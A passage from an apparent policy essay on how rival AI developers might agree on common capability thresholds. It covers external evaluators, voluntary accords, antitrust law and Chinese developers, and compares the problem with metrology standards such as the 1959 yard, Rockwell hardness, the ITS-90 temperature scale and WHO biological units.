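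At a threshold of 2, that difference in wording determines whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a reader of the public report could not have found out.

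An earlier review was more critical. In May, METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. It objected that Anthropic gave too much weight to a small staff survey with coarse questions, and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated. The February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished tests and internal monitoring, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. So a company can keep evidence from readers by summarising it, even if it redacts nothing.

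OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. A delay could matter because if a company is deciding this month whether to pass a common limit, a report next quarter will come too late to influence the decision.

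Both companies allowed outside checks voluntarily and could presumably stop. Illinois is the first American state to require them. Its law mandates independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Because the law lets developers choose their own capability thresholds, auditors won't have a common one to apply. AI could also advance considerably before the audits begin. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double three or four more times before 2028.

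### What each proposal would require

The proposals differ in how much an outsider would have to see, and in whether the evidence is inside the company at all.

| Proposal | What an outsider would need | Who sees it now |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own thresholds | Full test results, the elicitation used, and the reasons for the verdict | METR for automated research at Anthropic; OpenAI's assessors within their agreed scopes |
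| An agreed level of harm | The same results, plus numbers of attacks, losses and the effect of safeguards | Nobody sees all of it |
| Training compute | Records of every training run | METR has seen compute data at Anthropic; the public mostly has estimates |
| Pretraining loss | The model's predictions on a shared text it has never seen | Anyone for open-weight models; for closed models, the public has developers' figures on their own texts |
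| Several measures | Scores of finished models, monitoring tests, research speed and the use of computing power | METR has seen part of it at Anthropic |

Training compute is probably the easiest to check, because it leaves traces outside the training code. Suppose, with invented figures, that an inspector confirms that a company ran 20,000 chips for 90 days, and that each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so

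20,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

The training run's compute is above the European threshold and below the American one. An inspector could roughly check the figure against electricity use, but would find it harder to establish that no other run, in another data centre, contributed to the same model.

Checking pretraining loss would take more cooperation but perhaps not much time. Someone has to run the model on the text without revealing either one to the wrong people. An evaluator embedded in the company could bring in a secret text, run the model on it and publish only the loss per byte, from which competitors could learn little about how the company had trained the model. The evaluator would also have to confirm that the company had built its product from this same pretrained model.

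With a limit on harm, an outsider would lack evidence even with complete access to a developer, because banks, insurers, police forces and victims know more than any AI company about how many attacks happen and how much damage they do. However, anyone can challenge Anterola and colleagues' published assumptions without signing a confidentiality agreement. The company holds the evidence on safeguards, such as how often its identity checks let the wrong customer through. An evaluator could test those checks directly by trying to get past them.

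Embedded evaluators can already do much of what is needed to check results against a developer's own thresholds, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows. But they can't make a vague threshold precise. An evaluator who sees every result of a biology test must still decide whether the model's help was "significant", and that conclusion is an opinion, as the company's is.

Outsiders can calculate an index for models on sale, but a common limit would have to apply before release, and probably during training, when checking it would require more access. Research speed is the measure closest to the danger that Kaplan and Pachocki both want to prevent, but measuring it depends on the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted. If METR found that a company had exceeded a limit on research speed, competitors would largely have to take METR's word for it.

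METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to run the same procedure on both companies' unreleased models and publish the scores side by side, if both companies allow it. A second evaluator would have to repeat at least some of the tests before anyone could tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or from METR's methods.

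## Who would have to agree, and in what form

METR can check OpenAI and Anthropic against a common limit only after both have accepted one, and neither has. But on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked other developers to agree on shared limits, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Whether a company has reason to accept such a limit depends on what its rivals do and where the limit is set.

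### Why no developer wants to stop alone

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, were among them. They turned to the government because no company thought it could risk slowing down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains.

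In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose that two developers must each decide whether to stop at a limit. With invented numbers, the outcomes for the first developer are worth:

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| First developer stops | 3 | 1 |
| First developer continues | 4 | 2 |

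A developer gets one point more by continuing than by stopping, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both continue and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each by stopping together. A promise to stop doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs. A 1.5-point penalty for continuing does help, because it reduces the payoff for continuing to 2.5 if the rival stops and 0.5 if the rival continues, and in both cases the developer would do better by stopping.

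But the companies may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company that means this will not value winning the race alone so highly, because it would then own a system it might not be able to control. Say that continuing while the rival stops is worth 2.5 instead of 4. The developer now prefers to stop if its rival stops, and to continue if its rival continues. If q is the probability that the rival stops, then

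value of stopping = 3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

value of continuing = 2.5q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 + 0.5q

Stopping is better when q is above two thirds. This developer would stop without the threat of a penalty if it were fairly sure that its rival would stop too.

An agreement to stop gets harder to reach as more companies join. If the developer has one rival and is 90 percent sure that the rival will stop, it stops too. If it has five such rivals and a single defector would spoil the agreement, the chance that all five stop is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, and the developer continues. If embedded evaluators raised its confidence in each rival to 95 percent, the chance would be about 77 percent, and the developer would stop.

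The evidence is mixed on whether a company will pause alone. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", so a company will sometimes do so, at least briefly. Pachocki hoped that month for more such pauses, and *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as expecting voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established". But in February Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause because it feared that less careful competitors would carry on. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that both companies were heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, though OpenAI had postponed its own while it worked on safety.

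### Who gains from which limit

Even companies that all want a limit will want different ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leading company scores 160 on a capability index, its rival scores 155, and both gain 14 points a year. The rival is about 4.3 months behind (5 ÷ 14 of a year).

If they agree to stop at 165, the leader gets there in 4.3 months and the rival in 8.6, after which they are level. If they agree instead to gain no more than 7 points a year, the rival stays 5 points behind, but it now needs 8.6 months to cover that distance, so the leader's advantage in time doubles.

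A leader therefore has reason to prefer a limit on the speed of development, while a follower has reason to prefer a limit on capability level. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote this. Pachocki, Altman and Brockman, whose company was behind by Karpf's account, propose limits on level. Each proposal suits the company that made it, but this doesn't show that either company chose its proposal for that reason. Anthropic has also accepted a real disadvantage. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

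The choice of measure raises the same suspicion. OpenAI proposed the measure it had used internally for years, and a per-token limit would have suited its tokenizer better than Anthropic's.

### What companies have signed

Three agreements already bring competing developers together.

| Agreement | Who signed | Common capability threshold | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | None; each company sets its own | No penalty |
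| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Most large Western developers, but not Meta | None; each company defines its own tiers | The European Commission can enforce the law behind the code |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | None | No legal penalty |

At Seoul, each company promised to write a safety framework, to say at what point a risk from its models would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that point. This is close to a common limit in form, but each company chose its own level.

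The Seoul commitments do not appoint anyone to decide whether a company has broken them, so nobody was responsible for judging Anthropic's new policy. Under that policy, a pause can depend on what competitors do, which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop such a model "at all". Governments have since become less demanding. The declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, whereas the first summit's declaration, in 2023, focused heavily on safety.

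The EU code is also voluntary, but it explains how a company can comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. A signatory must set at least one tier that its model has not yet reached and state which risks it would accept. The Commission can ask whether a company's tiers are good enough, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments. The Commission might in time push companies towards similar thresholds, though the code doesn't require this.

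The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the six companies signed on 29 September, consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it calls for:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
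- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

All four concern how a company supervises itself. They would help enforce a common limit if one existed, but a company can have all four and still set its own capability limit. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they have a place to negotiate a threshold.

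Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, took it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which suggests he saw less need for anything further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed two weeks after calling the industry's warnings about AI "irresponsible". Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold or idle, and the Accord did not require Huang to accept that one might ever be necessary.

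Critics of these voluntary arrangements want different things. Londoño (2026) wrote *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He considers the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary document from the White House and some leading AI companies, in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and concludes that people should stop entrusting Amodei and other chief executives with so much power.

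### What the companies propose next

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release, mostly at the industry's expense. By mid-September OpenAI was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling the organisation on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers.

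FINRA's power over brokers comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, a government agency supervises it, and it can fine members or bar them from the industry. An AI body that companies could leave at will would have little of that power. It could still be useful, since somebody has to choose a shared test text or keep a capability index up to date.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to "who writes them". Cohere signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so it is willing to accept some rules. The danger he describes is real, because three companies writing a test could, without cheating, choose one that costs them little and a smaller rival a great deal.

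A few days earlier, Amodei (2026) had set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei doesn't put a number on the second, and he says that pacing does not mean halting training.

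Amodei (2026) gave numbers in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay calls for legislation that would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, admit embedded evaluators, observe a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pace their progress at the frontier. A developer that had trained a new leading model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

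The wait is easier to write into law than most thresholds because anyone can tell from a calendar when it ends, but it is less clear what starts it. Anthropic will apply it to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and a company can't judge that without some measure of capability and an idea of what its rivals have. If every developer used its own index, two might each conclude that the other was ahead, and neither would wait.

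Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days almost indescribably inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a far more dangerous level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks in total, while the 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would add a more serious 12 to 18 months. Häggström would not be satisfied with that either. He compares the industry to a driver near a cliff in thick fog, who needs to stop the car and not just slow down. Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

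Under Altman and Brockman's plan, developers would instead prove their safeguards at each of a series of thresholds. In their post, they cite keeping people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. OpenAI would use perplexity to measure progress, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

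A developer can use a perplexity score to decide when to stop and be examined, but an examiner needs a separate test of whether people can monitor the model. Constantin notes that the post sets no initial limit, names no one to check compliance and specifies no consequence for a company that ignores the rules. According to the post, society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. That reasonably answers who has the right to choose, but society has no obvious way to give developers a number.

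### What could make a promise binding

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment loses some trust. It may also lose staff, and Amodei thinks recruitment is one of the strongest pressures on AI companies to copy each other's good practices. These losses probably don't outweigh the gain from a better model, especially if the company can describe the breach as a change of policy.

California law already offers a stronger method. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. If several companies wrote the same limit into their frameworks, California could enforce it against each of them. But a developer may amend its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so a company that wanted to exceed the limit could remove it first. A $1 million fine is also very small compared with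 the cost of training a leading model.

The AI Act allows much larger fines, of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. A fine that large could change a decision like those in the table of invented numbers. But the Act sets no capability limit for the Commission to enforce. If it did, a company could respond by keeping its best model for internal use or out of Europe.

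A federal law could set the limit as well as the fine, but current proposals don't necessarily do so. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a blueprint that OpenAI published in June for turning recent and pending state laws into a federal framework, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Since the laws in California, New York and Illinois let each developer set its own capability thresholds, a federal law based on them would presumably do the same.

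### Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a society of engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the society had adopted because it said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and said such arguments belonged before Congress. Two AI companies that agreed to hold back better models because they thought racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

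The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies agree to. A shared test text or a common way of reporting pretraining loss restricts nobody's products, and courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards against their harms. A promise to add particular safeguards above a threshold restricts more. A promise not to train beyond a given level, which is what Pachocki means by a common limit, restricts output most directly. This may be why Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" while Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety. They can both be right, because a company can do a good deal without an exemption.

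In a closer precedent from European law, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The companies had met legitimately to discuss technical questions, then used the meetings to limit how good their products would be. An AI agreement would limit a danger instead of a benefit, and European law allows exceptions for agreements that do consumers more good than harm. Still, the case shows that a promise not to improve a product can be illegal even when the companies don't discuss prices.

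Standards bodies also carry antitrust risk. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a fire-safety association, and those members voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the association's standard-setting role did not shield the manufacturers from an antitrust suit. An AI body that gave Cohere and other small developers a real vote would be legally safer and would partly answer Gomez.

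Companies can avoid most of these difficulties by lobbying together for a law. American courts protect joint lobbying, even by competitors and even for a law that would restrict competition. A developer that obeys a limit set by Congress is not conspiring with anyone. The White House's approval of the Accord is no substitute for a law, because a president can't exempt companies from antitrust law by signing a document with them.

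### Chinese developers and makers of open-weight models

No Chinese company signed the White House Accord. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, as MiniMax and 01.AI did later, but none of the three was among the twelve companies in METR's comparison. In July 2025, however, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a risk framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Chinese organisations are therefore already familiar with the idea of thresholds, although a laboratory's framework doesn't bind Chinese companies.

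How much their absence matters depends on the danger. If the danger is that a model will help criminals carry out cyber attacks or make a biological weapon, one open-weight model above the threshold is enough to defeat an agreement among everybody else, because its developer can't take it back. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Such a release would also raise the baseline for a company like Microsoft, which compares its models with what people can already download.

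If the worry is AI that rapidly improves itself, fewer parties need to agree, because rapid research takes a great deal of computing power as well as a good model. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on exports of advanced chips to China while it seeks an agreement on safety. The controls make a Chinese lead less likely, which makes it easier for American companies to slow down. They may also make China suspect that a limit on speed is meant to preserve the American lead, and by the arithmetic above, such a limit would preserve it. Developers that are behind have more to gain from a limit set at a fixed level, which stops the leaders first.

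Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The most feasible is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI self-improvement would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. Inspectors could count missile silos from above, but a company's use of a model in its own research is much easier to hide.

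The United States and China were at least talking in the autumn. They took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, reports that OpenAI published its own ideas on 21 September, after US–China talks and just before Altman addressed the United Nations. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and incident-reporting procedures. It also wants the United States to lead, which may not appeal to China. Brookings (2026) saw a widening divide between the two countries at that summer's AI summits, one of which brought together all 193 members of the United Nations.

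Common measurements are probably the part China could accept most easily, because they would oblige neither country to stop anything. Open-weight developers would find them easier still, because they would not need to sign an agreement. Anyone can download their models, run a shared test on them and publish the results.

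## Where the comparison with the yard holds and where it fails

The laboratories that changed the yard in 1959 had to agree only on measurements. No manufacturer in their countries had to hold back a product as a result, as an AI developer may have to do with its best model if it accepts a common limit. The yard is therefore a better guide to agreeing on how to measure AI capabilities than to agreeing on limits.

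### What AI developers could copy

The six laboratories chose a length that differed from both the American and the British yard, so both countries changed theirs slightly and the laboratories didn't have to decide which had been right. OpenAI and Anthropic could likewise report loss per byte on a text that belongs to neither company, without deciding whose tokenizer is better.

Engineers had also used an inch of 25.4 millimetres for over twenty years, which made the agreement easier. The closest equivalent in AI is the figure of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which New York and Illinois copied from California. But familiarity is a better reason for choosing a unit than for choosing a limit. A slightly different inch would have served as well, whereas a limit of 10²⁶ operations can be wrong, and Anthropic now recommends a lower one.

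The survey foot shows how long a temporary exception can last. American officials tied its end to a future event instead of a date, and it lasted 63 years. If a common AI limit exempted models used only inside a company "until monitoring improves", companies would probably still be using the exemption long afterwards. With a fixed date, anyone who wanted an extension would have to ask for one, though some companies might ignore the date, as some surveyors have kept using the old foot past its official end.

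### A unit is not a limit

The yard is a unit for measuring length, and it doesn't limit how long anything may be. Capability thresholds set the point at which developers must act. On a British motorway, the mile per hour is a unit and 70 is a limit. The government could convert the signs to kilometres without changing how fast anyone may drive, or lower the limit to 60 without redefining the mile.

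AI thresholds require decisions about both a unit and a limit. An operation is a unit, and 10²⁶ operations is a limit. Loss per byte is also a unit, but nobody has yet proposed a limit for it. The companies' written thresholds don't separate the two decisions, and a phrase such as "significantly help" specifies neither a unit nor a limit.

The 1959 agreement is a precedent only for choosing a unit. Choosing a limit means deciding how much danger to accept and what to give up to avoid it, and laboratory directors have no special authority over that decision.

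A defender of the comparison can answer that the unit has to come before the limit anyway. The World Health Organization (WHO) set a unit for antibodies against COVID-19 in December 2020, before anyone knew how many units a person needed for protection. Scientists could then look for the protective level using comparable results. This is a good answer, and it suggests that developers should settle on a unit soon. Once companies can see roughly where a limit will be set, each can work out which unit would suit its own models and will be tempted to favor it, as nobody was in 1959.

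### What the two old yards had in common

By 1959 metrologists could express both yards in metres, so they could calculate the effect of the change before making it. Nobody can do the same for Microsoft's "medium-skilled" person and OpenAI's "novice", because there is no third quantity to convert them into.

But people had to create the metre too. French scientists meant it to be one ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator. As the National Bureau of Standards recounts, later surveys showed that their platinum bar had missed this length. When metrologists made a new bar in 1889, they matched it to the old bar and stopped defining the metre by the earth. A common reference can therefore be artificial, and even based on a mistake, as long as everyone compares things with it.

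AI developers could create their own references. Bytes already serve as a reference for loss, and hours of human work might serve as one for tasks. Hours of human work are far from ready for this use, since METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks for AI research report no human baseline, or only a score for 8 or 40 hours of work. By contrast, the Metre Convention was already 84 years old when the six laboratories relied on it to define the yard.

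The two yards were also nearly equal. The gallon shows what can happen when units are further apart. Britain adopted a gallon of 277.42 cubic inches in 1824, while the United States kept an older English one of 231:

277.42 ÷ 231 ≈ 1.20

The 1959 agreement shortened the American yard by 2 parts in a million but left the gallon alone, even though the British gallon is about 20 percent larger than the American one, a difference 100,000 times as great. In 1985 the Bureau still counted the gallon among the "very important differences" between the two systems. Company thresholds are even less comparable than the two gallons, which both measure volume. Some thresholds use different baselines, and Anthropic has no published threshold for cyber attacks.

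Developers arguably don't need to merge their old definitions. They could adopt a new measure alongside them and retest recent models with it. Replacing the gallon would have meant altering pumps, tanks and containers across a country, whereas only a few dozen leading AI models would need a new test. Merging what the companies have promised to do at their thresholds would be harder, because a new measure wouldn't make those promises more alike.

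### Results that depend on the tester and the year

A model's score rises as testers try harder to bring out its ability, and it may never settle on a final value, whereas more careful measurements of a table get closer to its true length.

Testers can make their results comparable by including the amount of effort in the definition of the capability. The capability is then a procedure-defined quantity, which exists only as the result of a specified test. If the rule specifies 100 million tokens and ten attempts, a tester who allows 200 million tokens has measured a different quantity, not the same one more accurately. Honest testers who follow the rule should get similar results, but they still won't know what a criminal with a larger budget could do with the model, so whoever sets the limit has to leave a margin for that.

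The passage of time causes a different difficulty. A plank that was two yards long in 1959 will still bridge the same gap, but a model with an unchanged score can become more or less dangerous as the world around it changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use a model to attack 1,000 companies a year and succeed against 4 percent of them, which makes 40 successes. Better defences then halve the success rate, but cheaper computing lets the criminals make five times as many attempts:

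5,000 × 0.02 = 100 successes

The defences have improved, the model is the same, and it does two and a half times as much harm.

A score can also lose its meaning when developers change their methods. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early that laws in several countries assumed more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude's training compute suggests the warning was justified.

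Limits on other dangers also go out of date. A council may lower the speed limit when houses are built along a road, without changing the length of a mile. AI developers could likewise keep a unit fixed and review the limit every six months. That answers the objection in principle, but agreement would be harder to reach than in 1959. The laboratories had to agree on the yard only once, whereas AI developers would have to agree on the limit at every review, knowing exactly where their own models stood.

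### Rockwell hardness

Some quantities in metrology are more like AI capability than length is. In 1919 Stanley Rockwell, who worked in a ball-bearing factory, invented a quick test of how hard a piece of metal is. Low (2001), in *Rockwell Hardness Measurement of Metallic Materials*, explains how it works. A machine presses a point into the metal with a light force and records the depth. It increases the force, holds it for a few seconds, returns to the light force and records the depth again. On the C scale, which engineers use for hard steel,

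hardness = 100 − (increase in depth ÷ 0.002 millimetre)

Each extra thousandth of a millimetre of depth lowers the Rockwell hardness by 0.5, so if the point ends up 0.08 millimetre deeper, the hardness is 100 − 40 = 60. Metal keeps yielding slowly under a steady force, so an operator who holds the force longer gets a deeper dent and a lower number. Low points out that no other method measures Rockwell hardness independently, so nobody can check the result against a truer value.

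National laboratories have therefore agreed on the details of the test. The values below come from the *Rockwell Hardness HRC Scale Definition*, published by BIPM, the bureau that the Metre Convention created. The last column lists what an AI test would probably have to specify.

| Part of the hardness test | Agreed value | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Diamond cone with an angle of 120° and a tip radius of 0.2 millimetre | The tasks |
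| Light force before the first reading | 98.0665 newtons, held for 2 to 2.9 seconds | The baseline, such as what people achieve without the model |
| Full force | 1,470.9975 newtons, held for 5 seconds | Elicitation, including tokens, tools and number of attempts |
| Wait before the second reading | 4 seconds | The rules for scoring |
| Temperature | 23 °C | Internet access and other test conditions |

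The forces look exact because they are conversions of round numbers, 10 and 150 kilograms-force. *Developing definitions of conventional hardness tests for use by National Metrology Institutes* (Low, Germak and colleagues, 2021) describes how the laboratories chose the other values. They varied one setting at a time and recorded how much the hardness changed. Some wanted the settings that gave the most repeatable results, even where industry's rules didn't allow them. After a vigorous debate, the laboratories stayed within industry's limits and picked the most stable values there, which for the holding times were the longest ones.

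AI evaluators could likewise double the token budget, then change the tools, then the number of attempts, and publish the effect of each change. They might then adopt the largest budget already in common use. However, a long hold gives a nearly settled result because metal yields more slowly with each second, and a large token budget may not give one.

The simulated 32-step cyber attack could become a standard test for AI, as the Rockwell test is for hardness, if evaluators agreed on every setting. A biological equivalent would be harder to specify because it depends on people as well as on the model. A laboratory can't standardize 150 novices the way it can standardize the tip radius of the diamond cone used in a Rockwell test.

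A fixed procedure also allows a kind of cheating. Users check their hardness machines on reference blocks of known hardness. According to Low, some equipment makers believed that most American machines would fail a full inspection of their parts, because technicians had introduced one fault to cancel out another. Such a machine reads correctly on the reference blocks but may be wrong on other metals. An AI company could similarly adjust its test set-up until a well-known model got the expected score. An outside evaluator would have to inspect the set-up as well as the score.

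Factories measure Rockwell hardness because it correlates with properties they need to know, such as strength and resistance to wear. An AI test would need similar evidence that its score correlates with real harm. The two experiments with biology novices showed that success at a computer doesn't guarantee success in a laboratory.

Agreement on hardness also came slowly. When NIST issued its first reference blocks in 1998, American industry's C scale differed from NIST's, most of all for the hardest steels, and some firms had to buy new diamond indenters. By 2021, a century after Rockwell's invention, the laboratories had published an agreed definition for one of his thirty scales. A later BIPM programme of work for hardness still includes deciding what counts as the edge of a dent.

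### The International Temperature Scale of 1990

Unlike Rockwell hardness, temperature exists independently of any particular test, but it is difficult to measure from first principles. According to Fellmuth's *Guide to the Realization of the ITS-90* (2018), governments adopted a practical scale in 1927 to avoid this difficulty and to replace conflicting national scales. They called it provisional, and their successors have revised it several times.

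The current version, BIPM's *The International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90)* (1989), assigns exact values to a series of fixed points, mostly temperatures at which pure substances freeze or melt. Indium, for example, freezes at 156.5985 °C and silver at 961.78 °C. For temperatures in between, the scale specifies which instrument to use and how to calculate the temperature from its reading. Over most of the everyday range, the instrument is a thermometer made of very pure platinum, whose electrical resistance rises with temperature.

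Suppose that a laboratory wants to measure temperatures between 0 °C and the freezing point of indium. It divides the thermometer's resistance in freezing indium by its resistance at 0.01 °C, the temperature at which ice, water and water vapour can exist together. For an ideal thermometer the ratio is 1.60980. If this one gives 1.60950, it reads 0.00030 too low. The error is assumed to grow in proportion to the ratio minus one, so when the thermometer later gives a ratio of 1.3,

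correction = 0.00030 × (1.3 − 1) ÷ (1.6095 − 1) ≈ 0.00015

The laboratory adds this correction to the ratio and uses an agreed formula to convert the result, 1.30015, into a temperature. The correction changes the temperature by about 0.04 °C. Two laboratories with slightly different thermometers will then report nearly the same temperature.

The AI equivalent is a capability index with better anchors. Reference models with assigned scores would be the fixed points, and specified benchmarks would be the instruments for each range of ability. Epoch AI's index already has two anchors, but a dozen open-weight models stored in many places would be safer than models a developer can withdraw.

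The history of the temperature scale also shows why the benchmarks should overlap. In 1927 one instrument covered temperatures up to 660 °C and another covered those above it. Aluminium freezes so close to 660 °C that its freezing point measured slightly above the limit on the first instrument and slightly below it on the second, so it had no official freezing temperature. If evaluators switched from an easy benchmark to a hard one with no overlap, a model could similarly score too high for the first and too low for the second, and have no official score.

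The scale's revisions have changed the official temperature of freezing silver, though silver itself has not changed.

| Version of the scale | Freezing point of silver |
|---|---|
| 1927 | 960.5 °C |
| 1948 | 960.8 °C |
| 1968 | 961.93 °C |
| 1990 | 961.78 °C |

The 1968 revision of the international temperature scale raised the value assigned to silver's freezing point from below 961 °C to above it, so silver at that point would have broken a 961 °C limit without getting any hotter. Physicists avoid confusion by marking which version of the scale a temperature refers to, and AI evaluators would have to do the same with their scores.

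The comparison is weakest at the top of the scale. Above the freezing point of silver, physicists use Planck's law, which relates the light from a hot object to its temperature, so they can measure far beyond the highest fixed point. The newest AI models are usually beyond the highest anchor too, but capability has no equivalent law. Physicists can also bring their scale closer to real temperature when they revise it. If *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) is right that AI has no scale with equal steps, good anchors would make an index repeatable but not accurate, though repeatability might be enough for a fixed limit.

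### Units for biological medicines

In the 1890s doctors in Berlin treated diphtheria with serum from horses, but some batches were much stronger than others. Nobody could identify or weigh the active ingredient. *Applying the science of measurement to biology* (Coxon, Longstaff and Burns, 2019) recounts how Paul Ehrlich solved the problem by comparing every batch with one reference serum. WHO still uses his method for many vaccines, hormones and blood products.

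WHO's experts have many laboratories test a candidate sample, then give it an arbitrary value in International Units. Other laboratories test their own material alongside the sample and use the ratio of the two readings to report a result in those units. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 units per millilitre. If one laboratory's test gives readings of 400 for the sample and 100 for a patient, and another's gives 60 and 15, both laboratories report 250 units per millilitre without changing their tests. NIBSC, the British institute that prepares many of these samples, says that the unit "has no existence other than in relation to" the sample.

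Each manufacturer of botulinum toxin defines its unit by its own reference sample instead of a shared one, according to *Update on Non-Interchangeability of Botulinum Neurotoxin Products*, so a doctor can't substitute 50 of one company's units for 50 of another's. AI companies' thresholds have much the same problem.

Early trials of COVID-19 vaccines also used different tests and units, so nobody could tell which vaccine produced the strongest response. *WHO International Standard for evaluation of the antibody response to COVID-19 vaccines* (Knezevic, Mattiuzzo and colleagues, 2022) compares three trials that reported average antibody levels of 157, about 657 and 14,703. WHO then organised a study in which 44 laboratories tested a common sample by 125 methods. The laboratories' results agreed much better when expressed relative to that sample.

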